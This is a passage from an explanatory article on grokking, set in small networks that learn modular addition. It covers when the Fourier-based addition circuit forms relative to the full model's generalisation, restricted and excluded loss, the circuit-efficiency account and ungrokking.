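# Delayed generalisation of algorithmic subcircuits: when part of a neural network computes correctly before or after the whole

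## What does it mean for part of a network to generalise before or after the whole?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes step by step until the function's outputs match a set of worked examples. In delayed generalisation of an algorithmic subcircuit, part of the network and the whole network start answering new questions correctly at different times. The part may already compute the right answers while the network's output is still wrong. In other cases, the network answers correctly for some time before the part that carries out the algorithm can do so by itself. Researchers have studied both cases mainly in small networks that learn arithmetic, where they can check every possible question and analyse the trained network part by part.

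### Clock arithmetic and the measures of learning

The standard task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and wrapping round on reaching a fixed number, the modulus. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a clock, on which five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. With a modulus of 97 there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible questions. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained their networks on 1,882 of these and held back the other 7,527. Training accuracy is the share of the training questions that a network answers correctly, and test accuracy is the share of the held-back ones. A network that had memorised the training answers and guessed the rest would have a training accuracy of 100% and a test accuracy of about 1%.

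For each question, the network gives each of the 97 possible answers a score, called a logit, and its prediction is the answer with the highest logit. The margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. Accuracy is the fraction of questions with a margin above zero, so it can stay the same while the logits change a lot.

Training lowers the loss rather than acting on accuracy directly. The loss is usually cross-entropy, −log(e^z_y / Σ e^z_k), where z_y is the logit of the correct answer and the sum runs over all answers. It can keep falling after every training answer is right. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that scaling up all the logits then reduces the loss without changing any prediction. Many training set-ups also add weight decay, which reduces all weights slightly at every step,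 so those that do little to lower the loss shrink towards zero.

### Grokking, and when it happens

In most machine learning, training and test accuracy rise more or less together. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, reported an exception. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the team at OpenAI found it by accident, after leaving a small network to train far longer than usual. The network was a two-layer transformer (the design behind today's chatbots) with about 400,000 parameters. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 8 follows 7. On division modulo 97, with half of all questions in the training set, training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. Grokking is generalisation to unseen examples long after the network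 has fitted its training examples.

The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of data. For composing rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training set held 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%. With large training sets, training and test accuracy rose nearly together. For one polynomial, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

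Weight decay matters just as much, though within a narrow range. Manir and Rupa trained a four-layer network on addition modulo 97 at seven strengths of weight decay, with three random starts each. At 0.00001, every run fitted the training set but none generalised within 400,000 steps. The mean delay was 220,000 steps at 0.0001 and about 25,000 at 0.001. At 0.002, only twice the best value, the network could not fit its training examples. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held the overall size of the weights at a chosen level throughout training and found that the delay grew exponentially with that level. Their fitted exponent of about 7.5 implies that holding the weights 10% larger roughly doubles the delay.

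Grokking does not require weight decay, and the million-step run of 2022 used none. But on smaller training sets, networks without weight decay usually get stuck, which Prieto and colleagues traced to rounding errors. The logits grow so large that the computer's arithmetic drops the smaller terms of the sum in the loss, the loss is computed as exactly zero, and learning stops. When they replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, the same networks generalised late without weight decay. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports that other penalties on the weights produce the same delay, and that a weaker penalty makes it longer.

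Several changes make the delay disappear. Prieto and colleagues eliminated it by removing the part of each update that only scales up the logits. They also eliminated it by encoding each input number as 14 binary digits, which makes the examples harder to memorise. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports that networks whose internal vectors were held to a fixed length generalised without a memorisation phase. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) confined a network to a set of directions worked out from the task beforehand. It generalised in 150 steps instead of 64,050, before it had fitted its training set.

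Such remedies don't always carry over to other arithmetic tasks. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) tested a one-layer transformer that combined fixed-length internal vectors with four other changes. It passed 95% test accuracy in all 25 runs, after 768 steps on average, while the unmodified network did so in only 8 of 25 runs within 50,000 steps. But the modified network failed in all ten runs on addition modulo 59 and in nine of ten on subtraction modulo 113.

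The task alone does not determine whether generalisation is delayed, either. In sparse parity, a network must say whether a few particular digits in a long string of ones and zeros contain an odd number of ones. Pearce and colleagues observed grokking on a version of this task, but in the set-up of *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), test accuracy reached the threshold 120 steps before training accuracy did. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that grokking occurs even in ridge regression, a linear model with weight decay, and that training settings can lengthen the delay or remove it. They call grokking a consequence of specific training conditions, which fits the experiments well.

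It is doubtful that much of this applies beyond small arithmetic tasks. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that grokking on other kinds of data has mostly required artificially large starting weights, and that the jump looks abrupt partly because accuracy is plotted instead of loss. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reports that grokking has been found almost exclusively in closed domains, and that the quantitative findings have not yet been shown to carry over to the training of large language models. The term "grokking" may also cover more than one phenomenon. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a late, sudden drop in test error in a linear network that cannot memorise its training data.

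### Parts, extraction and three times

Grokking as described so far concerns the full model, which is the network with nothing removed, judged by its ordinary output. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, with components or internal features as the nodes and the flow of information between them as the edges. Here, a subcircuit is a specified part of a network that carries out an algorithm or one step of it. It may consist of individual weights or neurons, a direction (a fixed mixture of many neurons), or a frequency component (the portion of a signal that rises and falls at one particular rate as the input number increases). Frequency components are included because networks trained on modular addition tend to represent numbers as positions on circles.

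Extraction isolates the part for testing. A researcher can delete all other weights (pruning), switch off all other neurons (masking), or keep only certain directions (projection) or frequencies (filtering). In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, for example, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) ranked the directions of a weight matrix by strength and kept the fewest top ones that preserved 99% of the network's test accuracy. Different procedures can give different results on the same network, so a result about a part means little unless the reader knows which procedure produced it.

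Three times then describe a training run:

- T_fit is the first step at which the full model's training accuracy passes a stated threshold.
- T_full is the first step at which the full model's test accuracy passes a stated threshold.
- T_part is the first step at which the extracted part's accuracy on unseen examples passes a stated threshold.

T_full and T_part are both generalisation times. If a threshold is never reached, the corresponding time counts as infinite. In Manir and Rupa's example run, which used a 99% threshold throughout, T_fit was 1,000 steps and T_full was 33,000.

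Thresholds differ between studies. Truong and colleagues require 99% accuracy for fitting but 90% for generalising, and Mehendale and Chopra put the onset of grokking at 95%. The choice makes little difference for a full model whose accuracy rises quickly. But if a part's accuracy rises from 60% to 99% over many thousands of steps, a low threshold could place its generalisation before the full model's and a high one could place it after. Comparing T_part with T_full is therefore safest when both use the same threshold.

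A first crossing also may not last. Hampton and colleagues kept training their two-layer networks after the crossing and checked them every 200 steps. Of the 25 unmodified networks, 22 later fell back to 95% or below at least once.

### Parallel and serial parts

Subcircuits come in two kinds, and T_part means something different for each.

A parallel part can do the whole task alone. It takes in the question and produces a logit for every answer, and the network adds these logits to the ones from its other parts. The usual rivals are a generalising component, which follows the rule of the task, and a memorising component, which stores individual training examples. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse about the simplest model in which this can happen. The correct label y is +1 or −1, and the output is a sum of two terms:

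f(x) = θy + z·w

The first term comes from a core feature that always agrees with the label, and the learned coefficient θ sets its strength. The second comes from irrelevant noise z, which the weights w can use to fit the training examples. Extracting the core term only requires setting w to zero, and that term alone has the right sign on every unseen example once θ is above zero. The full model's test accuracy is Φ(θ/‖w‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ‖w‖ is the size of the noise weights. With θ = 0.1 and ‖w‖ = 1, the core term is right 100% of the time, while the full model is right about 54% of the time. The full model reaches 95% accuracy only when θ is about 1.64 times ‖w‖.

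A serial part does one step of a computation and needs the other steps to produce an answer. The induction circuit in language models, which Barez and colleagues use as a running example, consists of two attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. Given the sequence A B C A B, the circuit predicts C. One head marks each position with the token before it, and the other uses those marks to find what followed B the first time. Because the marks alone don't give a prediction, a researcher testing the first head must supply a stand-in for the missing step, such as a new final layer fitted for the test. For any serial part, T_part is then the time at which the part and its stand-in together pass the test.

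A single test question, 8 + 5 on a twelve-hour clock, shows how either kind of part can be right or wrong independently of the whole. The correct answer is 1. In the parallel cases, we consider only the answers "1" and "4".

| Case | Part alone | Rest of the network | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, part first | "1" scores 2, "4" scores 0: right | adds 0 to "1" and 3 to "4" | 2 against 3: wrong |
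| Parallel, whole first | "1" scores 2, "4" scores 3: wrong | adds 0 to "1" and −2 to "4" | 2 against 1: right |
| Serial, part first | adds 8 and 5 to get 13: right | takes off 10 instead of 12 | 3: wrong |
| Serial, whole first | adds 8 and 5 to get 14: wrong | takes off 13 | 1: right |

If the same thing happens on most of the test set, T_part and T_full differ. The last line also shows that whether a part passes can depend on the stand-in. The faulty adder gives 2 and fails when a correct subtraction of 12 follows it, but passes when the second step is fitted to its error of adding one too many.

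In the part-first order, T_part is smaller than T_full; in the whole-first order, it is larger. Grokking, in which T_full is much larger than T_fit, implies neither order because it does not determine T_part.

Indirect evidence for one order is easier to find than direct measurements of both times. Barez and colleagues stress that internal and outward changes need not coincide, and they cite grokking on modular arithmetic, where a generalising circuit grows while the network still relies on memorised answers. That suggests the part-first order, although a growing circuit has not necessarily passed any accuracy threshold. They also report a case that fits neither order well, in which many attention heads improve gradually, their contributions add up, and only the total jumps. Mehendale and Chopra found that their networks' weight matrices compressed into fewer directions most steeply about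 900 steps after test accuracy had reached 95%. The full model was therefore already answering correctly while its internal structure was still changing fast, which is necessary for the whole-first order but does not establish it.

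## When does the circuit that does modular addition form?

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied when this circuit forms in a small transformer that adds modulo 113. They first worked out which algorithm the trained network uses, then measured how much of the network's output came from that algorithm at each stage of training. They concluded that the circuit forms over thousands of steps during which test accuracy hardly changes.

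### Addition by rotation

The algorithm treats numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by adding their angles. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, each hour is a turn of 30°, so 8 + 5 becomes 240° + 150°.

1. Look up the cosine and sine of each input. For 8 they are −0.5 and −0.866, and for 5 they are −0.866 and 0.5.
2. Combine them with the trigonometric identities for the sum of two angles:
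   - cos(240° + 150°) = (−0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(0.5) = 0.866
   - sin(240° + 150°) = (−0.866)(−0.866) + (−0.5)(0.5) = 0.5
3. Score each possible answer c by how close its angle is to the result, using cos(390° − 30°c) = 0.866 cos(30°c) + 0.5 sin(30°c). The answer 1 scores 1. Its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.866, 4 and 10 score 0, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

The highest score goes to 1, the correct answer. No step handles the wrapping round, because 390° and 30° are the same direction.

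The transformer does this with 113 positions and several circles at once. On a circle of frequency k, counting from 0 up to 113 goes round k times, so each number a has the angle w_k·a with w_k = 2πk/113. The logit of answer c is then approximately

logit(c) = Σ α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c))

where the sum runs over a few frequencies and α_k is the strength of each. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the correct answer. Several frequencies give the correct answer a wider margin than one would, since an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35.

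Nanda and colleagues matched each step to a place in the network. The sines and cosines come from the embedding, a table that gives every input number a list of 128 values. The multiplications happen in the attention layer and in the layer of 512 neurons that follows it. A fixed matrix then turns the neurons' outputs into logits, using only multiplication by constants and addition.

### How they trained the network and checked the algorithm

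There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The training set held 30% of them, about 3,830, and the researchers tested the network on the rest. They trained it for 40,000 epochs with AdamW, a common training method, using a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Each update used the whole training set, so an epoch is a single step. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

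Almost everything inside the finished network rose and fell regularly as the inputs increased, which was the first clue to the algorithm. A Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies, found only six sizeable frequencies in the embedding. Later layers made significant use of five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), known as the key frequencies. For 433 of the 512 neurons, waves of a single key frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output.

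Regular patterns could be a by-product of some other method of computing the answer, so the researchers also removed or replaced parts of the network and measured the loss. For comparison, a network that gave all 113 answers equal logits would have a loss of log 113, or about 4.73.

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with a sum of five fitted cosines | 0.47 × 10⁻⁷ |
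| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.72 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only ten directions in the neurons' outputs, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence. Keeping only ten of the 512 directions gives a lower loss than the whole network's, and removing those ten makes the loss higher than if the network gave every answer the same logit. These results would be hard to explain if the network did addition in some other way.

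No single frequency is essential, however. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five raised the loss significantly, but the loss had been close to zero. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, measured the effect using saved copies of the same network. The loss was 0.0002 without the neurons' contribution at frequency 14, and 0.024 without their contribution at frequency 52, the most important. A wrong answer has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69, so an average loss of 0.024 means that the network got at most 3.5% of answers wrong with the other four frequencies intact.

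### Restricted and excluded loss

Once the researchers knew what to look for, they could check copies of the network saved earlier in training. They built two progress measures, quantities that change during training before the visible jump in performance. Both start from one of these saved copies.

1. Run the copy on all 12,769 pairs. For each possible answer c, this gives a table of logits with 113 rows for a and 113 columns for b.
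2. Use a two-dimensional Fourier transform to rewrite each table as a sum of waves in a and b. Nothing is lost, since adding the waves together gives back the table.
3. Split the waves into two groups. Group G holds the waves that make up cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) at the five key frequencies. Group R holds the rest. The logits are then G + R.
4. For the restricted loss, keep G and the constant term, delete everything else, and compute the loss. For the excluded loss, delete G and compute the loss on the training pairs from what remains.

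G is a parallel part of the network. A low restricted loss means that G alone is enough to answer the questions, and a high excluded loss means that the network can no longer answer its training questions well without G. The excluded loss works as a test because memorised answers should be spread thinly over thousands of waves, so deleting a few waves should hardly affect those answers.

An invented example shows how the excluded loss can change while the training loss stays the same. Suppose that, on a training pair, the correct answer's logit is 20 higher than every other logit, which gives a loss of about 0.0000002. If the whole lead comes from R, deleting G changes nothing, and the excluded loss is also about 0.0000002. Later in training the lead is still 20, but 12 of it comes from G and 8 from R. The training loss is the same, but deleting G now leaves a lead of only 8, so the excluded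 loss rises to about 0.04.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked the sum of the squared weights and the Gini coefficient of the frequencies. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, so it is high when a few frequencies hold most of the weight.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

These measures divide the run into three phases, followed by a stable period.

| Measure | Memorisation (to epoch 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
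|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | stays low |
| Test loss | high | flat, still high | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Sum of squared weights | high by the end | falls | falls sharply |
| Gini coefficient | nearly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

During memorisation, the excluded loss falls along with the training loss. Removing the key frequencies therefore has little effect on the training answers the network has learned, so those answers must be stored elsewhere. The restricted loss is high because the key frequencies contain little useful information yet.

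During circuit formation, the excluded loss climbs, although training appears to have stalled if judged by the ordinary losses alone. The climb means that the network's performance on its training set depends increasingly on the key frequencies. The weights also shrink. Balcells found that the sum of squared weights was about 3.5 times larger just after memorisation than after grokking. Rotation gives the right answers with much smaller weights than memorisation does, and Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay drives the change from memorisation to rotation.

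During cleanup, the memorising component shrinks away and the test loss falls sharply. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarises these results, stating that "noise" from the memorised solution badly hampers the general algorithm until cleanup.

The main evidence that the circuit forms before test accuracy jumps comes from the long middle phase. By epoch 9,400, the excluded loss has finished most of its rise and the restricted loss has started to fall, but test loss has not improved. The embedding also changes early. In the saved copies that Balcells examined, two of the key frequencies were visible as small peaks after only 200 epochs. All five were visible by epoch 7,000 and were the major peaks by epoch 9,000.

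The circuit may not be fully formed at that point, though. The restricted loss starts to fall faster just as grokking begins, so the circuit is still improving while test accuracy rises. The Gini coefficient also rises most sharply during cleanup. Balcells found that the attention heads began to weight the two inputs equally only around epochs 9,000 to 10,000, although the order of the inputs does not affect their sum. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the sharp drop in test loss to weight decay, which refines the useful features by bringing each neuron closer to a single frequency. On that account, cleanup improves the generalising component as well as removing the memorising one. These measures suggest that the circuit is well developed before test accuracy jumps and is completed during the jump.

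### How early do the key frequencies give correct answers?

These results don't determine the part's generalisation time, T_part, because they measure loss rather than accuracy. If the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the others on every question, accuracy is 100% but the loss is still close to 4.73. The key frequencies could therefore be giving correct answers before the restricted loss falls noticeably. A rising excluded loss shows only that the network relies on G for its training answers, but G might still be wrong on most unseen pairs.

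An appendix to the 2023 paper plots accuracy when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits. Nanda and colleagues report that this filtering improves performance during training, and conclude that the network "figures out how to generalize modulo deleting noise before it removes the noise". The part is therefore correct before the whole, since the key frequencies alone give the right answers while the full model still fails. The researchers don't name an epoch at which the filtered accuracy passes a particular threshold, so their result shows the order of the two times but not how far apart they were. The restricted loss suggests that the filtered accuracy passed such a threshold after epoch 1,400, and the full model's accuracy did so at around epoch 10,000.

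Balcells measured the gap in loss instead. The loss from the key-frequency terms alone fell before the test loss did, and during grokking it was 10,000 to 100,000 times smaller. It was also the same on the training pairs as on all pairs. If these terms had been storing individual training answers, their loss should have been lower on the training pairs.

Even so, the filter is not a clean test of unseen examples, because it uses the network's logits on every pair, including the training pairs. Keeping only waves in a + b is roughly the same as averaging the logits over all pairs with the same sum, and the network has memorised about 30% of those. What it memorised can therefore affect the filtered answers to held-out questions, so a network that had only memorised might do better than chance on this test. The high restricted loss at the end of memorisation suggests that this effect was weak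 in this run, but does not rule it out.

Two studies from 2026 tested parts of other networks without this leak. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained simpler networks, with one layer of 256 neurons and no attention, on addition modulo 97. Swaroop saved each network when its training accuracy first reached 99%, found the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights and its phase (how far along the wave starts), and rebuilt the network from perfect waves with those frequencies and phases. The rebuilt networks already had substantial accuracy on held-out pairs, while the originals' accuracy was near zero.

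That would put T_part, for a modest threshold, at or before T_fit, much earlier than the three phases suggest. But Swaroop's procedure measures a different part. It uses only the weights, so memorised outputs can't affect the result, but it also replaces every weight with an idealised one. It therefore measures how much of the algorithm can be recovered from the network's frequencies and phases, even where the actual weights are too rough to carry it out. The input weights of Swaroop's networks also followed square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, whereas the transformer's embedding used smooth sines and cosines.

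Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, used a different training method to train 20 networks, each with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, on addition modulo 31. At intervals, they fitted a new final layer to the hidden layer's outputs, using only the training pairs. They never put this new layer into the network, so it did not affect training. In every run, the hidden layer with its new final layer reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did.

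The period examined, from update 4,500 to update 12,000, was chosen before the runs started. During this period, every training answer stayed correct and the training loss varied by less than 8%, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. This is stronger evidence than the 2023 plot that the part works before the whole, because the held-out pairs were not used in the fitting and the result held in all 20 runs. However, the part tested here is the hidden layer with a stand-in for the final step, which is a serial part and not the key-frequency portion of the logits. The share of the hidden layer's variation that depended only on a + b also stayed small, rising from about 2% to 12%.

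### Steady progress or a lucky find?

Before this work, one proposed explanation of grokking was a random walk. A network that has fitted its training set can change its weights in many ways without making its training answers worse. Beren Millidge suggested in 2022 that training might wander among these equally good settings until it reached one that generalises. Test accuracy should then jump when the walk reaches that setting, with little sign of progress beforehand.

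Nanda and colleagues argue that their measures rule this out for modular addition. The excluded loss rises smoothly for thousands of epochs before grokking, so the network approaches the solution gradually. Each update in their run also used the whole training set, so random choice of examples could not have caused any wandering. Apart from rounding errors, the only randomness was in the starting weights.

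Weight decay is the obvious candidate for what steers the network towards the circuit. When the researchers trained the same kind of network without it, the excluded loss did not rise and the network did not grok, which suggests that the circuit never formed. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) likewise describes weight decay as a threshold that determines whether the Fourier structure appears. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) isolates the effect by simulating a network whose weights could shrink only in ways that kept the training loss at exactly zero. The network generalised after about 1,000 steps, and the circular representations emerged along with this. A steady pull towards smaller weights was therefore enough to produce both the delay and the circuit, without the network having to find the circuit by chance.

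It is less clear how the circuit starts. Sines and cosines in the embedding are of little use until later layers multiply them, which those layers can't do until the embedding produces them. Nanda and colleagues consider the same puzzle for induction circuits and suspect that the random starting weights contain faint fragments of many circuits. Training would then strengthen the fragments that fit together, and each would become more useful as the others improved, which would speed up the final stage. They present this as speculation and allow that random wandering may still play some part. The two frequency peaks that Balcells saw at epoch 200 fit the idea, but they could also have developed during those first 200 steps.

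### How far the result extends

The same account held when Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights. Each network developed its own three or four key frequencies. Removing them raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it. All five networks finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times. This suggests that the starting weights affect how long the circuit takes to develop much more than they affect memorisation.

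Other set-ups changed the timing or removed the delay. With at least 60% of the pairs in the training set, the transformer generalised at once, and with 10% or 20% it did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. With a modulus of 53, the network needed five times the weight decay to grok. With a modulus of 401, where 30% of the pairs is a much larger training set, there was no delay. Nearly all the networks that generalised under weight decay had logits close to a sum of cosines at a few frequencies. The fit was worst in a network trained on 80% of the pairs, where two frequencies accounted for 64% of the variation in the logits.

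Nanda and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They studied small transformers on a simple task that a single circuit can solve, whereas larger models use many circuits for much harder tasks. Working out the algorithm took a lot of manual work, and the two losses apply only to a network that adds by rotation. Calculating those losses also requires the key frequencies, which the researchers identified from the finished network. The measures change well before the jump but can't be used to predict when it will come. The researchers say they lack a general notion of the critical point at which a gradually improving circuit takes over the output.

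## Why can the whole network be wrong while a part of it is right?

In the most common account of grokking, the generalising component is already right on unseen questions, but the memorising component adds larger logits for wrong answers. Test accuracy therefore rises only when the balance between the two changes.

### A worked example

Suppose the training set did not include the question 60 + 70 modulo 113. The generalising component gives the right answer, 17, a logit 2 higher than any other. The memorising component has stored nothing for this pair, but its weights still produce an output, which happens to give 45 a logit 6 higher than any other.

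| Question | Generalising component | Memorising component | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training pair | right answer ahead by 2 | right answer ahead by 6 | right answer ahead by 8 |
| 60 + 70, unseen | 17 ahead by 2 | 45 ahead by 6 | 45 ahead by 4: wrong |

Setting the memorising logits to zero leaves 17 ahead by 2, so the extracted part is right even though the full model is wrong. This disagreement doesn't appear on the training set, because both components favour the right answer there.

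Weight decay can reverse the result. At every step, AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, and then adds the update that comes from the loss. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the factor is 0.999. Suppose that nothing but decay acts on the memorising component, that its logits are proportional to its weights, and that the loss holds the generalising component's lead at 2. After t steps, 45 is ahead by 6 × 0.999^t − 2, which is negative once

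t > ln 3 / (−ln 0.999) ≈ 1,098

The full model therefore answers 45 for 1,098 steps and 17 from then on, although the memorising logits shrink by the same fraction at every step. This smooth decline can produce a sudden jump in test accuracy. If the memorising logits' lead varied between 5 and 7 across the unseen pairs, accuracy would stay at zero until the first answer changed at step 916 and reach 100% when the last changed at step 1,253.

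Real networks usually take longer. With these settings, Nanda and colleagues' transformer took about 8,600 epochs to go from memorising to generalising. One reason is that larger logits on the training pairs reduce the loss, so minimising the loss helps sustain the memorising component too. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured the net effect in one-layer transformers. The squared size of the weights shrank at about 0.24 times the rate expected from decay alone. At that rate, the example would take nearly 4,600 steps.

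Other factors left out of the calculation make the change happen earlier. The generalising component usually grows during this period. In a two-layer network, the logits also depend on products of weights, so they shrink twice as fast as the weights, which would cut the 1,098 steps to about 550.

The most important assumption is that the generalising component keeps its strength. Weight decay acts on all weights alike. If both components shrank at the same rate, 45 would always have three times the lead of 17, and the answer would never change. The loss must therefore support the generalising component more than the memorising one.

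### Why the loss supports one component more

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that training comes to favour the generalising circuit because it is more efficient, meaning that it produces larger logits for a given weight norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). Larger logits lower the training loss, while weight decay acts like a penalty on the squared norm. If the memorising circuit needs twice the generalising circuit's norm to produce the same logits, it incurs four times the penalty. Training can then reduce the total of loss and penalty by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one, even when the training loss is already close to zero.

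Efficiency explains which component eventually dominates, but not why this takes so long. Varma and colleagues add that training builds the generalising component more slowly than the memorising one. To test whether these conditions are enough for grokking, they ran a simulation that replaced the two circuits with fixed lookup tables. One table was right on every question, and the other was right on the training questions and wrong on the test questions. Training could change only the strength of each table.

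Each table's strength was the product of two adjustable numbers. The update to one number is proportional to the other, so a table with a small starting number grows slowly. The generalising table started at 0 and 0.005, and the memorising table started at 0 and 1 and had twice the norm. The generalising table stayed weak until about step 2,500 and then replaced the memorising table, and the test loss fell late. When the generalising table had twice the norm, it never grew. When both tables started from the same numbers, the test loss fell along with the training loss.

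The simulation shows that the conditions are sufficient, but not that real networks meet them, so Varma and colleagues also tracked the two components in a transformer learning addition modulo 113. They counted the part of the logits that fits cos(w_k(a + b − c)) at any of the 56 possible frequencies as the generalising component, and the rest as the memorising component. By step 200 the training accuracy was perfect and the weight norm was at its peak. By about step 1,500 the generalising component gave the correct answer a higher logit than the memorising component did. The test loss started to fall at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000.

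This order fits the account, but unlike in the worked example, the memorising component's logit for the correct answer rose between steps 200 and 1,500 while the total weight norm fell. A falling norm is therefore not a sign that memorisation is fading. Varma and colleagues suggest that training was removing weights that contributed to neither component. They also warn that their method probably counts some memorised output as generalising, and that it tracks the correct answer's logit rather than that logit's lead over the others. The run therefore doesn't show when the generalising component first became accurate on unseen pairs.

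### The critical dataset size

Under the efficiency account, the amount of training data should also matter. A rule that works for every pair needs the same weights however many pairs the training set contains, whereas memorisation needs more with each added pair. Memorisation should therefore be more efficient than the rule for very small training sets and less efficient for large ones. Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the critical dataset size. It depends only on the two efficiencies, so it should be the same whether weight decay is strong or weak.

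They first checked the premise on networks that could only memorise and networks that almost purely generalised. They trained the first kind on random answers. They trained the second kind on large training sets and checked that the cosine terms made up more than 95% of the size of the logits. The norm needed for a given logit rose with the size of the training set in the memorising networks and stayed level in the generalising ones. It also varied widely between random starts, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm than some of the generalising ones.

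The efficiency account predicts that a network can lose its ability to generalise, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the omitted pairs dropped to nearly zero while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%. This drop occurred over a narrow range of subset sizes, and the range was almost identical at every strength of weight decay. Networks often forget old material when they train on new material, but here the researchers only removed examples. Ordinary forgetting would not explain the sharp threshold either, so this result supports the efficiency account well.

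Near the critical size, the two components are about equally efficient, and a network might settle on a mixture that gets only some unseen pairs right. This outcome, called semi-grokking, is not guaranteed under the account, since training could also settle on one component alone. Varma and colleagues looked for it in 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs. At least six runs ended with intermediate accuracy, including one at 83%. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. In one of these, test accuracy remained near 55% for ten million epochs and then rose to 100% as the weight norm dropped. The researchers suspect training had found a more efficient version of the generalising circuit.

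However, the critical size depends on the network's starting point. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached 70% test accuracy, but networks that had already generalised kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone determined the result, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues accept that the concept of a critical size is oversimplified, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

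### A small subnetwork and a large one

The cosine method separates logits but doesn't show which neurons produce them. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for the two components among the neurons of a network trained on sparse parity. Each input was a string of 40 values, either +1 or −1, and the label was the product of three of them. The network had to learn from 1,000 examples which three mattered. It had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, and the researchers trained it five times with a weight decay of 0.01.

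Merrill and colleagues extracted the part that controlled the output by ranking the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and deleting them from the smallest upwards. They kept the smallest set that still reproduced all the network's predictions. This set was large before grokking and shrank by orders of magnitude at the same time as test accuracy jumped. By the end of training, it had six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. Three values of ±1 have eight possible combinations, so eight neurons are enough to detect each combination separately, but Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version that needs only six. They suspect that the trained networks use something similar.

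They then traced these few neurons back through training. Until shortly before the jump, their average norm was similar to that of the other neurons. It then grew rapidly while the others slowly shrank. The neurons that had been most active during memorisation grew slightly at first and later faded away. In the worked example, this corresponds to the lead of 2 growing while the lead of 6 shrinks.

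We can't tell from these measurements whether the small subnetwork was right before the whole network was. Merrill and colleagues recorded how often its predictions agreed with the full network's on 100 test strings, not how often they were correct. Before grokking, the full network was right about half the time, so a perfect subnetwork and one that guessed at random would each have agreed with it on about half the strings. The small subnetwork started to grow so late that any head start was probably short.

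The memorising component can also be right on some unseen questions. Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer on addition, and its test accuracy was above chance before grokking. The accuracy matched the share of test pairs whose reverse was in the training set, which suggests that the network had learned that a + b equals b + a. On division, where the order matters, test accuracy before grokking was near zero.

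### Is weight decay necessary?

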